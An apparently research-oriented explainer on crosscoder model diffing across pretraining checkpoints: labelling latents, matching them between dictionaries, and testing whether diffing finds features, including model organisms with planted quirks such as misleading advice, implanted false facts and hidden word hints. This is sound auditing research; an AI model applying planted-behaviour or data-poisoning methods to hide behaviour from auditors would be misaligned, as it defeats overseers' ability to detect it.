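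A broad filter may leave far too many latents for people to review. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) used a language model to filter latents by giving a yes-or-no answer for each existing Neuronpedia label, and 11,470 latents passed. The study used them to select training data, where a long list is not a problem. A filter for human review would need a graded score or a narrower question.

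Labels usually describe a topic, while safety often depends on behaviour. A latent active on crime reports may be labelled "violence" without making the model more violent. It is more serious to miss a behaviour because the label doesn't suggest it. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, strengthening a latent labelled "OpenAI" in the open model GPT-OSS-20B made the model claim to be ChatGPT, which the label gave little reason to expect. Output labels would help catch such cases.

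Interventions can show whether the selected latents influence the behaviour. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) also used a language model to filter Neuronpedia labels for safety concepts, then strengthened or weakened the selected latents. Strengthening them by a factor of 2.5 reduced toxic output on harmful prompts by up to 32 percent, and weakening them increased it. These results support the selection as a whole, but don't show that each label is correct or that the filter found every relevant latent. An early pretraining checkpoint may also have no harmful behaviour to test, in which case the latent's promoted words are the best available evidence.

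### The price of a label

Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing labels with Llama 3.1 70B cost $200 per million latents, or a fiftieth of a cent each. Scoring costs much more, because the scorer has to read many more passages. These are their 2024 estimates for scoring one latent on 100 passages:

| Method | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 cents | 5.5 cents |
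| Fuzzing | 0.7 cents | 6.2 cents |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 3.6 cents | 31.5 cents |
| Simulation, token by token | 18.7 cents | $2.19 |

The two models gave similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores, so the more expensive one added little. At the Llama prices, labelling a latent and scoring it both ways costs about 1.3 cents. That comes to about $41 for the 3,176 candidates in Gemma's L1 dictionary, or $210 for all 16,384 latents in one of Bayazit and colleagues' pretraining dictionaries. Testing on 20 passages instead of 100 would cut the scoring cost by 80% but make the scores noisier.

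For a single pair of checkpoints, there is no need to label only the top-ranked latents. Labelling the whole dictionary also describes the shared latents, which helps to show whether a supposedly new latent has an older counterpart. Labelling fifty pairs costs about $10,000, and at that scale reusing labels from one pair to the next begins to save a meaningful amount of money. Agents need many more model calls per latent, so they make most sense for the few dozen latents whose first label failed.

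## Matching latents between successive dictionaries to reuse labels

Suppose crosscoder A compares checkpoints 1 and 2, and crosscoder B compares checkpoints 2 and 3. Both dictionaries describe checkpoint 2, but each numbers its latents separately. To reuse a label from A, such as 'nouns ending in "-ists"', we have to find the latent in B that the label describes. If we can't match the latents, a language model has to label B from scratch.

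New labels are easy to produce, but a labeller may describe the same latent in different words the next time, and the difference can be mistaken for a discovery. Relabelling also discards any corrections that a person made to the old labels. Matching helps check the candidates too, because a latent that looks new in B may not be new if it is active on the same text as an old latent in A.

Most of the labels that carry over belong to shared latents. A latent exclusive to checkpoint 3 nearly always needs a new label, because its decoder vector for checkpoint 2 is close to zero and gives us no direction to compare with A.

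### Differences between dictionaries of the same model

Two dictionaries can differ a great deal even if the model hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder vector and its decoder vector both matched it to the same latent in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Only 42 percent of the latents were shared, and only 30 percent were for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents. The share of latents that appeared in just one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained, and was still about 35 percent with nine for Pythia.

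Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in another dictionary about 75 percent of the time, though many latents reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The 75 percent doesn't contradict the 42 percent, because they used a smaller dictionary and a looser test, requiring only a decoder cosine of 0.7. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average cosine of only about 0.35 between matched latents in networks that solve physics equations.

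All these figures come from single-model dictionaries of fully trained networks. If crosscoders for pretraining checkpoints behave similarly, a large share of B's latents will have no match in A for reasons unrelated to training. A missing match is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned or lost anything.

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between dictionaries with longer training, and less with larger dictionaries or more active latents per token. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than those using TopK, a close relative of BatchTopK, even at the same sparsity. Lower overlap is a disadvantage of BatchTopK, but rewriting some labels is a minor problem compared with the false exclusives that an L1 penalty creates.

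In GPT-2, the latents that did not reappear were active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones, and removing them affected the model's predictions much less. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9 percent of their labels, compared with 11.3 percent of the stable latents' labels. Detectors for word fragments, like the one for "-ans" in early Pythia, are typical of early checkpoints, so labels from early training may be the hardest to carry over.

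### Comparing directions at the shared checkpoint

Let **a**_i be the decoder vector that latent i in A has for checkpoint 2, and **b**_j the one that latent j in B has for the same checkpoint. Their cosine similarity is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{a}_i \cdot \mathbf{b}_j}{\|\mathbf{a}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{b}_j\|}$$

Both vectors describe the activations of the same checkpoint, so directions that turn during training don't affect the comparison. This is a good reason to use overlapping consecutive pairs. With pairs 1–2 and 3–4, we would have to compare directions at checkpoint 2 with directions at checkpoint 3, and the comparison would fail if the turn near step 1,000 came between those checkpoints.

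Some vectors have no meaningful direction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) leaves out latents whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less, because most of them have collapsed during training. With crosscoders, it also makes sense to leave out latents whose vector for the shared checkpoint is close to zero.

The simplest way to match is to give each latent in B its nearest neighbour in A. Several latents may then claim the same partner, as in this table of cosines:

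| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **A3** | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

A1 and A2 are both closest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 because 0.90 is the highest value leaves A2 with B2, at only 0.40, and the three cosines add up to 2.05. One-to-one assignment instead looks for the pairing with the highest total. The usual method is the Hungarian algorithm, which begins by subtracting every cosine from the largest in its row. This turns similarities into costs:

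| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| **A2** | 0 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| **A3** | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |

Next, it subtracts the smallest cost in each column from the whole column. Only B2 changes:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| **A2** | 0 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| **A3** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

Now we can choose one zero from each row and column. A2 has a zero only at B1 and A3 only at B3, which leaves B2 for A1. The cosines are 0.88, 0.75 and 0.85, for a total of 2.48. No other pairing has a higher total, because changing a whole row or column by a constant changes the total cost of every complete pairing equally, and no remaining cost is below zero. In larger tables, such a set of zeros often doesn't exist at this point, and the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until it does.

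In practice, it makes little difference whether latents are matched by nearest neighbours or one-to-one assignment. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of shared latents with both, and the matches that Gerasimov and colleagues found by the two methods overlapped by about 98 percent. Nearest neighbours are easier to compute, and conflicts between them show where a latent may have split or merged. One-to-one assignment has the drawback of giving every latent a partner, even when the match is poor.

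Paulo and Belrose's examples show what happens to labels when the partner is poor. The labels are shortened here:

| Similarity | Label in one dictionary | Label of the matched latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Country abbreviations in Supreme Court citations | Characters inside a longer word |
| 0.44 | Place or institution abbreviations in legal citations | Punctuation marks |
| 0.75 | Percent signs after numbers | Percent signs after numbers |
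| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency | Adverbs of frequency |

They picked pairs with two accurate labels from above 0.7 and pairs with one accurate and one inaccurate label from below it, so the table exaggerates the contrast. It still shows that a latent can have an accurate label but no real counterpart in the other dictionary.

### Same direction, different text

A high cosine alone does not justify copying a label. In about 65 of the 109 near-parallel pairs that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma's L1 dictionary, the two latents were active mainly on different text, so copying a label from one to the other would have mislabeled the second. These pairs come from one dictionary in a fine-tuning comparison, so we can't infer from them how common the problem is between successive pretraining dictionaries.

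Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matches between separate dictionaries, using models that process images. Li removed a latent from the model's activations, then separately removed its match from another dictionary, and compared how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the original latent. In the three settings, 12, 41 and 70 percent of pairs passed. In the setting where 12 percent passed, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 failed.

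A control by Li clearly showed that decoder directions are weak evidence that two latents match. Li kept a dictionary's decoder vectors but shuffled its encoders, so that each latent was active on image patches that belonged to another latent. Every matched pair had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

Li also gives a formula that combines direction and activation. Let f_i(x) and g_j(x) be the activations of the two latents on the same text. At the shared checkpoint, one latent contributes f_i**a**_i to the activation and the other contributes g_j**b**_j. The squared difference between them, as a share of the old latent's contribution, is

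$$E = \frac{\sum_x \|g_j(x)\,\mathbf{b}_j - f_i(x)\,\mathbf{a}_i\|^2}{\sum_x \|f_i(x)\,\mathbf{a}_i\|^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here r is the overall size of the new contribution divided by that of the old one, c is the cosine of the directions, and ρ is the cosine of the activations:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\,g_j(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x f_i(x)^2\,\sum_x g_j(x)^2}}$$

For latents that are active on few tokens, the activation cosine ρ is almost the same as the ordinary correlation. The difference E is small only if c, ρ and r are all close to 1. With r = 1 and c = 0.95, E is 0.20 when ρ = 0.95 and 0.86 when ρ = 0.6.

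Li accepts a match if E is at most 0.25. This rule incorrectly predicted the removal test result for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based only on encoder and decoder directions. Li added the rule after seeing the main results, but it still made fewer errors than the direction-only rule on new images and on a new sample of latents.

For labels, the size ratio r is unimportant. If B's latent is active on the same text as A's at half the strength, the old description still fits. Choosing the most favourable r, which is cρ, reduces the difference to

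$$E_{\min} = 1 - c^2\rho^2$$

This difference is at most 0.25 when cρ is at least 0.87. The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is too low by this standard, because at that cosine the difference would be 0.51 even if the activations agreed perfectly.

### Starting each dictionary from the previous one

Another option is to keep the numbering consistent from the start. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this for pretraining checkpoints of Pythia and GPT-2 models with a method called SAE-Track. The method trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the first checkpoint, then starts each later checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one's weights. Later dictionaries need less than a twentieth of the training steps, and latent 500 in each usually develops from latent 500 in the one before.

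The method relies on activations changing gradually. Xu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, one training step moves an activation by less than any chosen amount ε if the learning rate is small enough. For most of Pythia's run, saved checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound between successive checkpoints grows to 1,000ε.

A latent can keep its number from one dictionary to the next while its meaning changes. Xu and colleagues followed 256 randomly chosen latents through the training of Pythia-410M and found three patterns. Some latents kept responding to the same word, others shifted to a different word or a broader concept, and the rest began as noise and gradually came to respond to a recognisable word or concept. Reusing labels by number alone would mislabel the latents that shifted, and a latent marked "no clear pattern" might never be checked again, even if it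 later became meaningful.

Xu and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, but the idea could extend to crosscoders. B's weights for checkpoints 2 and 3 would both start as copies of A's weights for checkpoint 2. Latents exclusive to checkpoint 1 would be useless in B, so we could reset them to make room for new features.

This would bias B towards shared latents, because each carried-over latent would start with equal decoder vectors for the two checkpoints. If training stopped too soon, real changes could still look shared. Training a second B from random weights and comparing the two counts of verified exclusive latents would show whether this is happening.

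A less intrusive measure is to give each new crosscoder the same random starting weights, which needs no extra training and doesn't favour shared latents. Another team successfully matched dictionaries from adjacent layers of Gemma 2, all of which began from one seed, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed explains this success.

Gerasimov and colleagues make dictionaries more repeatable by pooling the latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and starting a new dictionary from the latents most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as a standard one. However, this selection could remove the latent for a rare new feature. For triage, the new dictionary would be more useful as a stable set of shared latents with long-lasting labels than as a place to look for exclusive latents.

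### One crosscoder for many checkpoints

A crosscoder trained on every checkpoint at once needs no matching, because each latent has a single index, activation and label for the whole run. Ge and colleagues trained a crosscoder of this kind on 32 snapshots of Pythia.

Each Pythia-1B activation vector has 2,048 numbers, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents needs about 67 million encoder and decoder weights for every checkpoint it covers. For 32 checkpoints, that is 2.1 billion weights, about twice as many as the model itself has. Every training batch also needs activations from all 32. The method doesn't suit monitoring a run in progress, because adding a checkpoint means retraining the dictionary, and the new dictionary would have to be matched to the old one.

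The bias towards shared latents may also get worse, since a latent exclusive to one checkpoint now reduces the error in only one of 32 reconstructions. The dictionary could easily leave out features that appear only briefly.

Overlapping groups of three, the size that Bayazit and colleagues used, are a reasonable compromise. A crosscoder for checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 and another for 2, 3 and 4 share two checkpoints, so we can require a match to have a high cosine at both. This makes accidental matches less likely.

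### A rule for reusing labels

When separate crosscoders already exist, this rule decides whether a latent in B can take its label from A:

1. If the latent's decoder vector for the shared checkpoint is close to zero, write a new label.
2. Otherwise, find the latent in A with the most similar direction at that checkpoint. Check that the match is mutual, meaning that B's latent is also the nearest neighbour of A's.
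3. Run both dictionaries on the same text, several million tokens if possible, and compute the activation cosine. Continue only if cρ is at least 0.87.
4. Test the old label on new passages: 30 that activate B's latent, at all strengths, and 30 similar ones that don't. Keep the label if its detection score is at least 0.8.
5. If any test fails, write a new label and record the old one beside it as a possible relative.

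The thresholds are starting points. The 0.87 comes from Li's limit for image models, and the 0.8 is a convention. Here is how the rule would treat four invented latents with mutual matches:

| Old label | c | ρ | cρ | Old label's score in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Reuse |
| Formal legal language | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.52 | | New label |
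| Plural nouns | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.58 | | New label |
| The noun "woman" | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.72 | New label |

The latent for legal language keeps its direction but is now active on other text, perhaps because the model has begun to use the concept in news reports. The latent for plural nouns is active on the same words but adds something different to the activation, such as a prediction that a plural verb will follow. Its old label might still fit if it describes the activating text, but would probably be wrong if it describes what the latent promotes.

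The last latent shows why the label needs a new test even when direction and activation agree. Strong activations dominate ρ, so ρ can stay high while the latent becomes weakly active on many other words, such as "girl" and "mother". Testing the label on passages from the whole range of activation strengths reveals the change.

To see how reliable the last test is, suppose that about 6,900 latents, or 42 percent of a 16,384-latent dictionary, pass the tests for direction and activation, and that the old labels no longer fit 5 percent of these. Suppose also that a label that still fits is right on 90 percent of passages, and an outdated one on 65 percent. With 60 passages, the cutoff of 0.8 requires 48 correct answers. A label that still fits would miss the cutoff about 0.6 percent of the time, and an outdated one would reach it about 0.9 percent of the time. The test would therefore reject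 around 37 labels that still fit and accept around 3 of the 345 outdated ones.

Small changes are much harder to catch. A label whose accuracy has fallen from 90 to 80 percent would pass more than half the time.

At the 2024 prices, reusing 42 percent of the labels and checking each on 60 passages reduces the cost for the whole dictionary from about $210 to about $150. The saving is modest because reused labels still have to be scored. Reuse matters more when a person has already read and corrected the labels.

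Exclusive candidates in B usually stop at the first step, but comparing their activations with those of all A's latents is still useful. A high ρ means that A, which was trained only on checkpoints 1 and 2, already had a latent that activates on much the same text. The candidate could then be an old feature that only looks new, or a new computation that uses the same words. The reader can use the old label as a starting point for investigating the candidate.

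### Splits, merges and slow drift

A latent in A may split into several in B. Suppose that a latent for plural nouns for people is active at equal strength on 100 tokens. In B, one latent covers the 60 that are professions and another covers the 40 that are nationalities. Their activation cosines with the old latent are

$$\rho_1 = \frac{60}{\sqrt{100 \times 60}} = 0.77, \qquad \rho_2 = \frac{40}{\sqrt{100 \times 40}} = 0.63$$

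Both new latents fail the rule, even if all three directions are identical. But their summed activations match the old latent's exactly, so a quick test for a split is to sum the activations of latents that share a nearest neighbour and compare the total with that neighbour's activations. The old label can then serve as a heading, with a new label for each part. The same test in reverse detects a merge, where the summed activations of two latents in A match those of one latent in B. Joining the two old labels with "or" gives a draft label for the merged latent, which needs scoring like any other.

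Splits don't explain most failed matches in Li's experiments. Replacing a latent with a combination of up to eight latents from the other dictionary raised the number of passing pairs by at most five in each setting. Using a weighted sum of all the other dictionary's latents raised it by 41 to 62. Among pairs with a low encoder or decoder cosine, the weighted sum made at most 11 pass in any setting. However, these dictionaries all described the same finished model and were the same size within each setting. A model that is still learning may divide a broad concept into narrower ones.

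Some groups of latents have no one-to-one or one-to-several match. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different GPT-2 dictionaries occupied much the same region of activation space, but each dictionary divided the region differently, so individual latents seldom matched. Reusing old labels for such latents would be misleading, but a label for the whole group, such as "fragments of technical words", may still be useful.

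Slow drift is the hardest change to notice, because each step can pass the matching test. An activation cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. After five such steps in the same direction, the angle could reach 90 degrees, and the first and last latents would then activate on entirely different text. This case is extreme, but gradual change is normal in pretraining. Xu and colleagues took the text that most activated each latent at the end of training and measured how similar the model's activations on that text had been at earlier checkpoints. For broader concepts, the similarity mostly rose gradually. Directions also kept changing after a latent had acquired a recognisable meaning, and settled only late in training.

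Two precautions limit the errors that build up when a label is reused across successive dictionaries. The score has to meet a fixed cutoff each time, because a rule that allows a small drop from the previous score would let it keep falling indefinitely. Saving the passages on which the label was first written and running them through each new dictionary also helps. If the current latent is no longer active on most of them, the label needs replacing even if the score met the cutoff at every step.

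### The error rate of reused labels

There is little evidence on how often reused labels are wrong. Li tried to measure whether matched latents keep their names, using photographs in which people had outlined objects such as dogs and cars. A latent received an object's name if at least half its activation fell on that kind of object. More than nine in ten latents received no name in any setting, so Li considers the test inconclusive.

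When both latents in a pair had names, the names agreed in all 201 pairs that passed the removal test and in 29 of the 30 that failed. This is encouraging for reusing labels of simple objects, but it may not apply to latents with less obvious meanings. It also doesn't show that stricter matching makes labels more reliable.

Someone reusing labels across pretraining checkpoints can get a rough estimate of the error rate from a random sample of 200 reused labels. The labeller writes a new label for each latent without seeing the old one, and the scorer tests both on the same held-out passages. If the new label does clearly better for 10 of the 200, about 5 percent of the reused labels need replacing, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9 percent. Early and late pairs of checkpoints need separate samples, since labels probably go out of date faster while the model is changing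 quickly.

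## Testing the procedure where the right answer is known

Nobody knows exactly which features a real model gained between two checkpoints, so researchers can't check a shortlist directly. Instead, they build comparisons where they know the answer, by generating artificial activations, training a quirk into a model, or comparing a model with itself. None of the published tests below used pretraining checkpoints, so they show how the methods can fail but not how often they fail on pretraining checkpoints.

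### Artificial data and reserved latents

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken introduce the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary before training begins. Some latents belong to one model, some to the other, and the rest are shared. For two checkpoints, with E, L and S as the earlier, later and shared groups, the reconstructions are

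$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{early}} = \sum_{j \in E \cup S} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{early}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{early}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{late}} = \sum_{j \in L \cup S} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{late}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{late}}$$

A latent in L reads only the later activations and helps to rebuild only those, so training never pushes it to become shared.

To test the design, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated activations for two imaginary models from 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. Of these concepts, 102 were exclusive, 51 to each model. They applied a random linear transformation to the second model's directions, so a shared concept had a different direction in each model. They counted a concept as recovered if a latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

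Across five random seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder did. It also recovered more than a version of the designated-shared-latents method that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed after their own toy experiments. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably the case for real models. But the DFC also usually produced more false positives, which were "exclusive" latents that represented shared concepts or matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken graph both rates without giving percentages, so it is hard to tell how many extra false positives come with each extra concept recovered.

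All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, though the delay was shorter for the DFC. So stopping training early to save compute is likely to lose exclusive latents first.

The extra false positives arise because the number of reserved latents is fixed in advance. Reserving 5 percent of a 16,384-latent dictionary for the later checkpoint gives it 819 latents, however much the model has learned. If the model gained only 200 features, and each takes one latent, the other 619 have to represent something else or go dead. The size of the reserved group therefore doesn't measure change. Every latent in the group also has a perfect relative decoder norm by construction, so ranking them requires latent scaling or a causal test.

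The artificial data also leave out the cases that cause the most trouble in pretraining. Each shared concept is active at the same strength and on the same inputs in both models, so the data include no feature that starts weak and strengthens later, and no old concept that spreads to new text. Both would be simple to add. For example, a test could set 100 concepts in the earlier model to 30 percent of their later strength and count how many the procedure labels as new.

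### Planting features in real activations

Real activations are messier than artificial ones, but they can also contain a known answer. A researcher can choose a random direction **u** and a rule, such as "the token follows a semicolon", then add the direction to the later checkpoint's activations wherever the rule holds:

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{late}}(x) \;\to\; \mathbf{h}^{\text{late}}(x) + a\,\mathbf{u}$$

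After training a crosscoder on the altered activations, the researcher checks whether the shortlist includes a latent for **u**. Planting twenty such features, while varying the strength a and the rarity of the rule, shows roughly how weak or rare a feature can be before the procedure misses it. If the procedure finds 16 of the 20, its recovery rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 56 to 94 percent.

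This tests the dictionary, the ranking and the labels on real checkpoints. It can't test the causal step because the model's later layers never learned to use **u**.

### What the DFC found in real models

Jiralerspong and Bricken applied the DFC to two pairs of finished models from different developers. Their main comparison, between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, used 131,072 latents and reserved 5 percent of them for each model. Because they had no known answer to check against, they devised an exclusivity score. They trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate a latent's direction from one model to the other, and steered each model with its own version of the direction. Claude then rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

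The DFC's exclusive latents mostly scored near 5, the maximum. Those from a standard crosscoder, the 500 with the most extreme decoder norms on each side, included many more that scored 1. This favours the DFC, but a high score can also mean that the linear map translated the direction badly. One latent made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". This latent scored 5, although Qwen can surely represent islands. Other latents with perfect scores concerned hiking trails, severe winter weather and the Django web framework. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that exclusivity refers to a particular representation, not to whether the other model has the concept.

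Most of the reserved latents did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. About 5,100 on the Qwen side and 4,100 on the Llama side were interpretable, and Claude flagged 251 and 351 of them as worth a closer look. Many of the flagged latents came in pairs, with "exclusive" latents in both models for hacking, sexual content and attempts to bypass safety rules. The two models refused such requests in similar ways, so these pairs are probably false positives.

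The useful discoveries included a Qwen latent for the Chinese government's positions on sensitive topics and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Steering either latent substantially changed that model's answers. The standard crosscoder found a broader version of the Chinese latent and a latent for partisan American politics, but they ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd by decoder norm, so someone reading only the top few hundred would have missed both.

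Repeating the training with different random seeds changed the list considerably. Across three runs with identical settings, Jiralerspong and Bricken list ten kinds of politically relevant exclusive latent:

| Found in | Kinds of latent |
|---|---|
| All three runs | Chinese government positions |
| Two runs | Hong Kong, Taiwan, Chinese lending abroad, American exceptionalism |
| One run | Falun Gong, origins of COVID-19, South China Sea, Native American history, conservative opposition |

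The runs found nine, three and four of the ten. A reader with only the second run would not have known about the other seven. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that, in preliminary experiments, the DFC worked poorly for comparing base and fine-tuned models because it produced mirrored latents on the two sides. The same problem is likely when comparing two checkpoints of one training run, since they are also closely related.

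### Models with a planted quirk

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to show a particular behaviour. Because they know what they added, they can check whether a comparison with the original model finds it.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, developed a crosscoder for fine-tuning so narrow that the resulting change barely affects the reconstruction error. They reserve 20 percent of the dictionary for shared latents and give those latents more of the active places. The remaining 80 percent, the group N, can have different decoder vectors in the two models and must also predict the difference between the two activations:

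$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \Big\|\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{late}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{early}}\right) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j\left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{late}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{early}}\right)\Big\|^2$$

This term has a weight of 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstructions worse. The sum excludes shared latents, so they can't absorb the change.

The choice of training text strengthens the signal further. Kassem and colleagues had the original model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran all the answers through both models. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely than ordinary web text to contain traces of the new behaviour.

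The test covered ten models. Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice and then misbehaved more widely. Two had learned false facts from invented documents, one about baking cakes and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One gave hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers.

For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms. They read the text that activated each latent most strongly, steered both models with the latent, and tested the effect of removing it. In the cake comparison, the original model correctly rejected the claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, but endorsed it when steered with the top latent. By their count, Delta-Crosscoder found at least one causal latent for each of the ten models, the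 designated-shared design did so for six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents did so for four. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents succeeded on either four or five, since the paper's list of successes doesn't match its total.

Ten out of ten is a good result, but a method that works 75 percent of the time would also succeed on all ten about once in eighteen attempts. The ten models are also less varied than they might appear, because six come from the same kind of training. The standard for success was sometimes loose. For example, the latent for liking cats had weak, inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and in the original model it also led to mentions of dogs and dolphins.

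In a stricter part of the evaluation, a language model that didn't know the quirk had to infer it from five activating passages and two steered replies, which is closer to the position of someone reading a real shortlist. For the false facts and the bad advice, its scores were comparable to the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens, which had an agent interactively question the model with the quirk.

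### Counting false positives by latent

Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0 percent for Delta-Crosscoder and 40 percent for the designated-shared design. They count a false positive whenever none of the latents a method returns for a model passes the causal tests. But failing to find the planted behaviour is normally called a false negative. Under their definition, a method could return one useful latent and two useless ones for every model and still have a false-positive rate of zero.

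For triage, the share of selected latents that turn out not to be causal is more useful. Kassem and colleagues selected 30 latents across ten models and say that in most cases only the highest-ranked one was causal. If that were true for all ten models, 20 of the 30, or 67 percent, would be false candidates. Elsewhere they describe two causal latents for each of the six bad-advice models and two for the word-game model. Counting those, and one for each of the other three models, leaves 13 false candidates, or 43 percent.

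Reading two useless latents for each useful one takes little effort when the list has three entries. On a list of 300, it would mean 130 to 200 wasted readings. The model-level measure also becomes easier to satisfy as the list grows. If an irrelevant latent has a 10 percent chance of passing the causal tests, at least one will pass 27 percent of the time among three irrelevant latents and 88 percent of the time among twenty.

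Whether three is the right limit also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Kassem and colleagues expanded theirs to about 114,000 latents, the one or two causal latents became about six, each for a different harmful behaviour, so a fixed limit of three would miss about half of them. A planted-behaviour test should therefore report, at several list lengths, the share of planted features found and the share of selected latents that were false positives.

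### Comparing a model with itself

A method designed to find small differences between models may report some that don't exist. To check this, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that a latent's two decoder vectors are equally long, and none of the latents passed the causal tests.

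The same measure is surprisingly low for a real difference. In a comparison trained without the fine-tuning data, Kassem and colleagues report a most extreme score of 52.5, presumably meaning 0.525. At that score, one decoder vector is 90 percent as long as the other. The chat-only cutoff that Minder and colleagues use is about 0.83 on this scale, so it would discard this latent. A null comparison can therefore be used to set a cutoff suited to the method, instead of borrowing one from another study.

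A null comparison also gives an estimate of how many candidates are false. If 120 latents pass a cutoff in the real comparison and 6 pass it in a null comparison of the same size, then about 6 of the 120, or 5 percent, are probably due to training noise.

Identical copies make an easy test, however, because the difference between their activations is exactly zero on every token. These comparisons would be more demanding for a pretraining study:

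| Null comparison | What differs | Weakness it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint and a copy with all activations doubled | Size only | Norm scores that mistake growth for new features |
| A checkpoint and a randomly rotated copy | Direction only | Tests that mistake a turned feature for a new one |
| Two short continuations of one checkpoint on different samples of the same data | Chance details of training | Latents that reflect noise in the run |

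Without rescaling, the doubled copy would move every shared latent's relative decoder norm from 0.5 to 0.67. In the rotated copy, the norms should stay near 0.5, but ν would be close to zero for almost every latent, because two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The rotated copy imitates how directions rotate early in Pythia's training, and any latent the full procedure labels exclusive there is a false positive.

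### Auditing the discards

The tests so far use planted features. A researcher can estimate what the procedure misses in a real comparison by examining a random sample of the discarded latents as carefully as the shortlisted ones.

Suppose none of 300 randomly chosen discards turns out to matter. If a share p of all discards mattered, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives the upper bound:

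$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

So we can be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of the discards matter, but 1 percent of a 73,728-latent dictionary is still more than 700 latents.

| Discards tested, none important | Upper bound on the share missed | Upper bound on latents missed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | about 730 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 220 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 70 |

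Reducing the bound to ten latents would require testing about 19,000 discards. A 95 percent chance of catching a single missed latent would require testing 95 percent of all discards. Random audits can show that the filters aren't discarding large numbers of important latents, but they can't rule out the loss of a single rare and dangerous latent.

The bound also assumes that the reader recognises every important latent in the audit sample. If the reader recognises only 70 percent of them, the upper bound for 300 clean results rises from 1 percent to 1.4 percent, or about 1,050 latents. Mixing the sampled discards with shortlisted latents, without telling the reader which is which, prevents the reader from dismissing the discards too quickly.

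Kassem and colleagues say that latents outside the extreme tail of their ranking consistently had no effect on behaviour, but they don't say how many they tested. The result would be much weaker evidence if they tested ten latents than if they tested 10,000.

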